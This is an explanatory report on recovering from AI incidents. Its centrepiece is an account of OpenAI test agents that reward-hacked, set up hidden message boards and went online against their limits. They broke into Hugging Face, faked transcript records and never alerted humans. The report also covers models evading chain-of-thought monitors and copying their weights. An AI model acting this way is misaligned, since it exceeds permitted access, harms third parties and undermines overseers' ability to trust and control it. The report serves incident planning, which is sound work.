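# Recovery after a catastrophic AI incident

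## What recovery means after an AI incident

Recovery after an AI incident begins once people have stopped an AI system from doing further harm. They remove whatever is left of the system from places where it should not be, restore the services that the system or its shutdown damaged, and decide when normal operation may resume. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), applies the term "AI incident" to any unexpected behaviour of an AI system that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that an organisation or a society will tolerate. The term could cover anything from a chatbot that its maker withdraws for two days to an AI system that copies itself across thousands of computers until governments shut down networks to stop it. No catastrophic AI incident, such as the second example, has happened, so nobody has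 had to recover from one.

Three things may need to recover after an AI incident. The first is infrastructure, which includes the computers and networks that the AI system damaged and, after a wide shutdown, perhaps power and supplies. The second is the model, which its developer has to repair, replace or give up. The third is the confidence of the people who depend on both, including customers, regulators and the public. These may recover at different times. A hospital might reopen its records system within a day by running it without AI, while the developer spends months repairing the model and the regulator still refuses to allow the repaired model to be used.

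### Loss of control: costly or impossible to reverse

Loss of control is the gravest kind of incident. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. (A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, as the models behind chatbots can.) The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred only to "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording is more useful for planning because it separates cases where recovery is possible from those where it is not. Preparation can make a possible recovery faster or less costly, but if control cannot be regained, a recovery plan is useless and only what people did before the incident can help. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident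 Management*, bases a framework on this distinction.

A developer may also regain full control of a system and still have no safe way to bring it back. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) says recovery may not be possible if, for example, a base model, the general model from which a company builds its products, turns out to behave in catastrophically dangerous ways whenever it has access to outside resources. Recovery also depends heavily on who holds copies of the model. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one it has published for anyone to download. The paper leaves such open models out of its framework because the restrictions it proposes would be largely unenforceable for them.

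Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. Bengio and colleagues call them hypothesised, and report that some experts find them implausible while others take even human extinction seriously as an outcome. In February 2026, before the incidents of that summer, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In at least one laboratory study, a model had copied code and weights to new servers after researchers presented them to it as its own. But the models that Bengio's group reviewed could not reliably carry out the key steps of self-copying in the real world.

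### Weights, agents and training

Recovery from an AI incident is unusual largely because of how AI systems work. A trained model consists of weights, a very large collection of numbers that developers store in files. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model. A large developer runs many copies at once, and deleting one does not affect the others.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its work leaves behind files, accounts, altered settings and messages to other people, and switching the agent off undoes none of them. How much damage an agent can leave depends on where its owner deploys it. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, which resources and channels the AI system can reach, and which actions its permissions allow.

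Engineers usually can't remove a harmful behaviour by deleting a line of code. Developers shape a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If a shortcut scores well, training strengthens it, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The resulting behaviour is encoded somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything useful the model has learned, and similar training may produce it again in the next model.

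Sandboxes and chain-of-thought monitoring are two important ways for developers to check whether such habits remain after a repair. A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from other systems, where an agent can act without outside consequences. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or another program look for signs of trouble in the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Both methods can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so good conduct in a sandbox may not carry over to real use. They also report that penalising unwanted behaviour can produce models whose outputs evade monitoring, so finding nothing after a repair is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

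### The incident sequence

Computer security staff customarily handle an incident in six stages: preparation, detection, containment, eradication, recovery and review. This order comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which grouped the stages into four phases in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. In the 2025 replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues no longer treat incident response as a separate cycle. They explain that teams usually finished response and recovery within a day or two when the older guide appeared, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. They want it built into everyday risk management. Writers on AI incidents have mostly kept the older order.

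O'Brien and colleagues use a fictional case to show what the stages would mean for an AI system. A developer has released a language model, Model D, with internet access. A user asks it to work on a universal antiviral drug, and the copy working on the task begins to seize computing capacity meant for other users.

Before an incident, the developer writes down who may order a shutdown and agrees with customers on fallback operation, a way to run their service without the AI system it normally relies on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on ordinary software or human operators, and for some customers an earlier model. Disaster planners set two limits for such arrangements. The recovery time objective is the longest time a service may be down. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data or work, measured in time, that may be lost. If a pharmacy chain sets the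 first at four hours and the second at fifteen minutes, it has to be dispensing again within four hours and can lose no more than the last fifteen minutes of orders. A developer that has to go back to an older model could lose months of training.

In the story, the first signs appear between one and two in the morning, when about 15 per cent of requests get answers unrelated to the question. Over the next hour the share rises to about 30 per cent. Unsatisfactory answers reach a preset limit, and the service automatically closes to all but a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security staff have noticed that the stray answers all concern biology, and they conclude that someone has hacked the service. Later tests show that Model D itself was the source. The staff's mistake is realistic, because the AI Safety Institute expects staff to detect many AI incidents as ordinary cybersecurity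 incidents and to find the connection with AI only when they analyse the cause. That analysis is hard because AI systems behave probabilistically and seldom reproduce a fault on demand.

The head of the security team then shuts Model D down without waiting for the chief executive, who is asleep. This step, called containment, stops the harm from spreading but leaves the cause in place. Containment can also come too late. In another example from O'Brien and colleagues, a user works with a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling the account is enough if the developer acts early, but it doesn't help with that incident once the design has circulated.

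Eradication, or neutralisation, means removing every running and stored copy of the threat and every route of access. In an ordinary intrusion, the intruder's software is foreign, so the defenders delete it and keep their own. Model D is both the threat and the developer's product, so the developer can either destroy it or try to change it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that changing it may require significant experimentation, as well as testing to make sure that the repair has not caused new faults. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment with the threat still present would bring back the original danger.

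In cybersecurity guides, recovery is the stage at which systems return to service. In a wider sense, the word covers everything from neutralisation to normal operation. The usual method is to roll back to the last known good state, the most recent version that there is reason to believe was sound. For a company database, that might be the last backup from before the break-in. Model D's developer has no such date to go by, because earlier models may well have had the same fault without anyone noticing. It cancels its plans for further training and refuses to replace Model D with any earlier model until it has found out whether the earlier models have the same tendency.

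O'Brien and colleagues want a set process for authorising redeployment, with extensive testing that ideally involves outside auditors, and an "extremely high bar" for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. Such a requirement is a restart condition, a test that paused work or a withdrawn system must pass before resuming. If no repair is robust enough, the developer should consider decommissioning the model. They also warn that service contracts, which may promise customers a minimum percentage of uptime, could push a company to cut the process short and redeploy a dangerous model, and they advise developers to write exceptions into the contracts beforehand. Developers should tell customers with safety-critical services about the problem first, along with their options for a replacement. Developers should also settle before release what refunds or credits they would owe,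 so that the cost does not influence the decision to restrict a model.

In the review, the developer establishes what caused the incident and why its earlier risk assessment missed it, possibly with help from auditors or even competitors, and uses the findings to prepare for future incidents. Model D's developer also urges the whole industry to wait until a suitable test for this kind of behaviour exists. Until then, it argues, no existing model trained with more than 70 per cent of Model D's computation should have internet access, and nobody should release a new model above that size. Other companies would then be subject to a restart condition because of another developer's incident.

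The story leaves out the hardest part of a real loss of control, searching for copies of the model, because Model D never leaves its developer's servers.

### Relapse and reinfection

Harm can return after an apparently successful recovery, and the remedy depends on how it returned. A relapse is the return of the same harmful behaviour after a repair, in the same model or a related one. For example, a developer might retrain a coding agent that has learned to delete the tests its programs fail. The deletions stop, but a few weeks later a successor that went through similar training starts deleting tests too. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 included a relapse.

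Reinfection means that a surviving copy, credential or foothold lets the threat back into a system that staff had cleaned. Suppose a company wipes a runaway agent from all its servers but overlooks a copy on a contractor's machine and a password that still works. When the contractor reconnects, the agent returns, even if the developer has repaired the official model. Staff who mistake a relapse for a reinfection will hunt for copies that do not exist. Mistaking a reinfection for a relapse is probably worse, because staff will retrain one model while the old one still runs elsewhere.

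### From deployment corrections to response plans

Research on what to do after an AI incident is only a few years old. In 2023, most work on catastrophic risk from advanced models concerned tests before release, and O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do if a dangerous model got past those tests. Their "deployment corrections" are ways of restricting a model already in use, from blocking individual users to shutting the model down completely. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted the idea as one part of a layered defence. By late 2025, law and regulation included loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes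 it as a systemic risk.

The response plans of 2025 and 2026 contain far more on containment than on recovery. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, groups its recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, with no separate heading for recovery. Gruetzemacher includes a section on recovery but concedes that it needs expansion. The emphasis on containment is understandable, since nobody can rebuild much while the harm continues. But a plan that stops there leaves a government or a company with a shut-down system and little guidance on which version of a model to trust or who may declare the emergency over.

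No AI catastrophe has happened, so evidence on those questions has to come from other sources. The AI incidents of 2026 are the most similar because companies had to contain and repair real systems, though the incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe. Laboratory experiments let researchers measure whether a repair has removed a fault, but under much simpler conditions than an emergency. Recoveries from cyberattacks, accidents and blackouts show the whole process from shutdown to normal service, including its costs and delays. Few of them involved an AI system, and none involved one that could copy itself. Planning exercises are the only source that covers events on the scale of a catastrophe, but they record what people think they would do in a situation that none of them has faced.

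## OpenAI, July 2026: a repair followed by a relapse

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had caught agents misusing the same environment, repaired the damage and restarted the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong. Most of the exact dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

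The incident was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data, while Hugging Face lost credentials, some private data and some source code. The models ran on OpenAI's own machines, and OpenAI describes no case in which an agent copied a model elsewhere, so the company could end the incident by switching them off.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In each task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part. OpenAI ran both without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most they could do.

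### Warnings in May and June

Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, and many were not allowed to use the internet. They could install software from a package server, a store of ready-made program components inside OpenAI's network. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because the source files were on the internet and the agent had no access to it. The agent tried to break into the package server to get the files, but failed.

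On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed several instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not make clear what the team did next.

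Agents gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June. The next day a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By the end of June, OpenAI employees had seen the message board at least twice, a month apart, and the agents were still using it.

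### The repair of 5 to 7 July

The eventual response began as an effort to fix a broken service. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package server and it stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account, unfamiliar plug-ins and altered settings, and concluded that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, kept its stored data as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials.

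Over that day and the next, they built a new server. They stopped giving new workloads the login that agents had shared, blocked the known route to administrator rights and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

This was competent work by the standards of ordinary incident response. The responders closed the hole they knew about and replaced the compromised server instead of trying to clean it. The repair seemed to hold for a day, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. OpenAI allowed the tests to restart on 7 July.

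METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers runs that began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and it worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) At 00:06, when the new server had been running for less than 47 hours, agents were on the internet again through a weakness that the repair had not covered. By the end of 8 July, agents also had a new message board.

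### From relapse to intrusion

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had left exposed on the public web, and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for its users. The agents also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

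OpenAI did not stop the attack. According to METR, a large share of the agents, including the ones that coordinated the others, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and cleaned up its systems. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

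OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. It concerned unusual use of credentials on the package server and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and were taking over part of a research cluster. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had stored on an outside account and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The two companies thus learned that they were probably investigating the same incident.

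On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator rights. This was close to a reinfection, but not quite one, because nobody had cleaned the server since the rebuild. If OpenAI had removed the rogue accounts on 14 July but overlooked those files, any agent that found them could have undone the cleanup.

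The evidence suggests that the return on 8 July, by contrast, was a relapse. METR traced the main message board to an agent that showed no awareness of any earlier board. About five hours earlier, other agents had started a separate board by another method. Agents therefore invented the message board at least twice within roughly a day of the restart. OpenAI says it had wiped the server, and the investigators relied on its word. The behaviour could return without anything surviving on the server because it came from the model.

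### Why the repair failed

The tests that resumed on 7 July, after the repair, used the same research model that had carried out the intrusion. It was given the same kind of task, with tens of thousands of agents running in parallel. The responders had fixed an outage and a security flaw, but the model was just as likely as before to look for another flaw.

The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July also lacked information that their colleagues had. OpenAI says they did not know about the message board or understand how significant the communication between agents was. Someone who sees only a compromised server will reasonably ask how to secure it, but someone who also knows that agents have been swapping methods of getting online since May has reason to ask whether these models should be running at all. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response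 Failure* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security teams, accordingly focuses largely on gaps in monitoring and governance.

The second clean-up, which began on 19 July, went much further than the first. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 server storage areas that agents had used for messages. Unlike in the first clean-up, they also acted against the model itself.

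| | First repair, 5–7 July | Second clean-up, from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | OpenAI rebuilt it | OpenAI removed it from the research environment |
| Outbound network access | OpenAI blocked known routes | OpenAI at first denied all of it |
| ExploitGym | Runs resumed on 7 July | OpenAI blocked it completely |
| IM1 | Stayed in use | OpenAI stopped all training and use, and locked away the weights |
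| Models derived from IM1 | No action reported | OpenAI stopped training and using them |

Finding every version of the model took time, even inside one company. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

If OpenAI had removed the package server on 5 July, instead of two weeks later, it would probably have blocked this particular attack, whatever the agents' training had taught them, because they used that server to get out. Containment is also much quicker than retraining. But OpenAI would still have depended on having found every other way out, while testing models that specialise in finding them. Containment alone can be enough for a restart if the people approving it know they have no other safeguard, but on 7 July they didn't know that.

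### What OpenAI found about the causes

OpenAI names four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its staff used chain-of-thought monitors to review recorded training and test runs and find where these patterns came from.

They found that the reward hacking began in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. In one of the training runs that contributed to IM1, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a spillover from exercises that train models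 to work in teams.

The difficulty of the tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. Both findings suggest that agents broke the rules mostly when permitted methods had failed and they had plenty of reasoning budget left.

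The number of impossible tasks may be even higher. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. If that is right, models must have "solved" some impossible tasks by other means. OpenAI's scoring would have allowed this, because it checked only whether the flag was correct.

The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about tasks. It comes from OpenAI's own review, which looked for these behaviours in hindsight. A rising rate during training also does not prove that training on those examples led to the attack, and OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed".

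In another experiment, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The weights were the same, so the behaviour must have depended heavily on the setup, and better instructions might have been an easy part of a repair in July. They probably should not have been the only part. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, would still leave seven. The original instructions had also told agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents went to great lengths to get around that.

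### What the outside investigators add

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board.

METR disagrees with OpenAI mainly about motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to cheat with. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct flags without Hugging Face. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the effort could not have improved the agents' scores.

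The figures behind this are rough. An AI classifier labelled 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, with about 60 per cent classed as mainly after the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's post also describes agents reasoning about the scorer, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. The emphasis matters for planning a repair, because hiding the answers better would have done little about agents that already had them.

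The investigators also found that the agents did not keep one another in check. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

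About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer. They still matter for recovery, because staff checking whether a repair has worked will read the same kind of transcript.

The investigation leaves much unsettled. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. They could not run IM1. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective and whether the planned fixes were adequate. There is therefore no outside finding on the central question of why the July repair failed. According to The Decoder's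 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

### What a restart test would have needed

OpenAI mentions no condition for the 7 July restart beyond the security fixes. The easiest one to add would have been asking every team that used the package server what it had seen agents do there. Reports of what teams saw in late May and on 27 June would have changed the diagnosis. The responders had also kept the old server's stored data, so they could have searched it for the agents' messages before giving new agents access to the replacement.

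The next requirement would have been to test IM1 itself under the conditions that provoked its earlier behavior. It would have worked for days on tasks from the unsolved 198, in a sealed copy of the environment with no physical route to the internet. IM1 would probably have passed a short trial on easier tasks. After the real restart, agents took about three hours to get online and most of a day to set up a message board.

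A small trial would also have been likely to miss the problem, because agents appear to start message boards rarely, though they commonly join them. If two agents in 20,000 would start a board unprompted, it would happen in only about one in fifty trials of 200 agents, and the other forty-nine would look like successes. Testers could instead plant a message from a supposed fellow agent and watch how the others respond. Even then, a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, since models often recognise tests.

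Monitoring would have had to cover the restarted runs. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It later estimated that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks studying this behaviour, and a known case is easier to catch than a new one. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the run continued even though the alarm had worked and staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing.

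For that reason, the test would have needed someone in charge who had the authority to say no and was advised by both security staff and people who understood the model's training. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. No customer used IM1 and OpenAI had no plans to release it, so a longer pause in July would mainly have delayed some measurements.

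## Hugging Face, Maersk and SolarWinds: removing an intruder and rebuilding

Hugging Face spent mid-July 2026 cleaning up after AI agents broke into its network. It did not yet know whose agents they were, so it could not ask anyone to switch them off and could only make its own network trustworthy again. Security staff have long experience of that job. Two older cases show parts of it that Hugging Face did not have to face, though neither intruder was an AI system and neither case came near a catastrophe. In 2017, destructive software wiped out most of the network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which rebuilt it around one surviving copy of a key server. In late 2020, US agencies learned that spies had been hiding in their networks for months after getting in through software made by the company SolarWinds.

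### The order of work

Nobody can rely on what a compromised computer reports about itself. An intruder with administrator rights can alter its logs, hide files and disable its alarms, so a clean scan proves little. Responders therefore replace whatever they cannot vouch for, usually in this order:

1. Scope the intrusion by listing every machine, account and outside service that the intruder reached.
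2. Preserve evidence. Responders copy logs, memory and disks first, because rebuilding a machine destroys the traces on it.
3. Cut off access everywhere at once. An intruder who loses one entrance and keeps three will use those three to make new ones.
4. Rebuild from clean sources. Responders wipe each affected machine and reinstall it from a copy that predates the intrusion, or from the original supplier.
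5. Replace credentials, which include passwords, keys and the digital tokens that programs use to identify themselves. A stolen password that still works invites reinfection.
6. Watch for the intruder's return, ideally for longer than the intruder would be willing to wait.

Working out how far an intrusion has spread takes time, and the intruder still has access while defenders do it. Cutting access early stops the harm but may leave entrances that nobody has found yet, as OpenAI discovered after its repair of 5 July. How long to wait depends on what the intruder is doing. Hugging Face's intruder was copying data out hour by hour, so speed mattered more than completeness. The SolarWinds spies had been reading quietly for months, so a few more days of study did comparatively little extra harm.

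### Hugging Face: reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, two weeks after it locked the agents out. It covers about 17,600 actions over five days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, breaks them down:

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up channels for commands |
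| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

About 44 per cent of the activity fell on 11 July, a Saturday. The agents did much of their earlier work on other companies' machines and were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days. Most of their actions achieved nothing, according to extracts from the timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The defenders still had to pick out the few successful steps from thousands of failed ones.

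Hugging Face was lucky to recover as much of the record as it did. While removing the agents, it obtained some of their logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and it matched those logs against its own. The 17,600 actions are those it could recover this way, so the true number may be higher. A more careful intruder would have left less evidence. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, published by iTnews, reports that these agents even left their encryption keys behind.

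The keys mattered for the clean-up because Hugging Face's first search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen passwords and tokens as it found after decoding the agents' traffic. If it had replaced only the credentials from the first search, three-quarters of the ones it now knows about would have kept working. This is a strong argument for replacing every credential an intruder could have reached, without waiting for proof that it was stolen.

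Reading so much material by hand would have taken too long, so Hugging Face turned to AI models. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

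Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an incident, but it did not conclude that commercial models should lose their safeguards. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, adds that a procedure for requesting an exception from a model's maker is no substitute for having such a model. The advice would matter more after a real loss of control, when the commercial models might be switched off or might belong to the same family as the system under investigation. In either case, responders could reasonably use only a separate model. They would also need enough computing power to run it, which a company like Hugging Face has and a hospital probably does not.

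The timeline is still Hugging Face's own account. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police, but noze notes that no independent analysis had appeared when it wrote its summary. OpenAI also contributed to the reconstruction, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies' interests differ enough that their agreement on the main events is some evidence that the account is accurate.

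### Rebuilding about a third of the infrastructure

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt "the compromised nodes" (individual machines in its clusters), but it did not say how many. The widely repeated figure of about a third of its infrastructure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the industry body published on 27 July after hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it. iTnews takes the figure from it. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, also gives the figure and says that Hugging Face's team reviewed the text.

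The figure therefore seems sound, but neither iTnews nor Lee explains whether it means a third of the machines, of the clusters or of the computing capacity. It also doesn't show what share the agents had taken over. The agents had scattered harmless pieces of code from their test around the network, and these closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder deep inside an operating system. Whenever responders could not tell which they were looking at, they rebuilt the machine, so the job took longer than they had expected.

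Lee defends that choice by saying that the agents had filled the logs with invented and incoherent text. An investigator who tried to work out what had happened on each machine might follow events that never took place. Rebuilding also works against tricks nobody has recognised. It requires downtime and labour, and is practical only for a company that can reinstall machines automatically from prepared images, as a large cloud business usually can.

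A rebuild is safe only if the images it starts from are sound. The agents had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, so the company had to check whether they had done so. It compared its published packages and images with their expected digests, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, and all of them matched. Its review found no unauthorised changes to the code. OpenAI later reported that an agent had altered a private repository and proposed the change as a draft, which triggered an automatic test run. The draft was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached a live system, which may be why the review found nothing.

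OpenAI came closer to losing its clean source. From 9 July, its package server held a software image that an agent had put there under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. But if staff had created or restarted one of the test machines that used the image, it could have installed the agents' code automatically, and the installation would have looked normal and approved.

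Hugging Face had to do more than issue new passwords. The agents had taken a signing key, which the company's systems used to mark login tokens as genuine. They could use it to make valid tokens, so cancelling the stolen ones would have achieved nothing until the company replaced the key. The agents had also found a shared account with administrator rights over several clusters, the result of a configuration mistake made long before. Changing that account's password would not have fixed the mistake, and another intruder could have exploited it. Hugging Face first replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then widened the effort, which iTnews describes as eventually covering every credential.

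Hugging Face also recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was records of searches and five datasets with solutions to security tests. For most users the advice was a precaution, but the agents had started with logins that users had left exposed, and Hugging Face could not itself stop users from doing that.

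The last step was to watch for the intruder's return. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had raised signals during the attack, but nothing had combined them into an alarm severe enough to reach someone on a weekend. The company changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake logins and servers. Employees have no reason to touch them, so any use is a reliable sign of an intruder, and AI agents are poor at telling them from real ones.

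Neither company has reported a second break-in at Hugging Face. That is good evidence that the rebuild kept the intruder out during the first week, when some agents at OpenAI were still running and could reach the internet. It is much weaker evidence for the period after 20 July, because OpenAI had begun switching the agents off and a rebuild is only really tested while the intruder is still trying to get back in.

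### Notices to more than 100 organisations

Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked. Many others found out only when OpenAI told them. The count grew for months:

- By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also used exposed logins to enter four accounts at four other services. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) quotes the company as having found nothing else on the scale of Hugging Face.
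- On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces on further websites.
- By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

The notices to more than 100 organisations cover any unauthorised activity, not only break-ins, and OpenAI describes some cases as models using internet access in unintended ways. Hugging Face is still the most serious case it has identified. The notices come from a review of OpenAI's models' activity in general, so many may concern agents that had no part in the July attack.

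The traces that Fortune describes are odd and mostly minor. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. They exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and those requests wrote their queries to a crime database into a log that anyone could read. The log included somebody's access key. Such traces can be dangerous even after the agents that made them have gone, since anyone reading the log could have copied the key.

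OpenAI's review shows how slow scoping becomes once an agent has been on the open internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the material comes to roughly 50 petabytes and that OpenAI expected the work to take months. One computer reading a gigabyte every second would need about 19 months to read it all once. OpenAI can use many computers, but the volume explains why an organisation might hear in September about something that happened in May. On 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) still described the review as under way.

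Each recipient of a notice has to carry out the six steps. Hugging Face had security staff on call and spare machines, but a teacher with a wiki has neither and probably cannot do much beyond deleting the edits and changing a password. After a larger incident, many more recipients would be in the teacher's position, and whoever sends the notices would need to include instructions that an amateur can follow.

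### Maersk: one surviving copy

Hugging Face could rebuild a third of its systems because the other two-thirds were still running, but Maersk had almost no working systems left. On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya, which the US and British governments later attributed to the Russian military, spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then moved from machine to machine without human direction, scrambling their disks and demanding a ransom. Paying did not help, because its makers had provided no working way to restore the data. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports that Maersk's staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the global network, which was too late to prevent the damage.

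Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, made between three and seven days before the attack. But it had no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that list users and machines and control who may log in to what. Without one, the other backups were of little use. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world, and each continually copied its data to the others. This meant that if one broke down, the rest carried on, but nobody had planned for a program that would destroy all of them at once.

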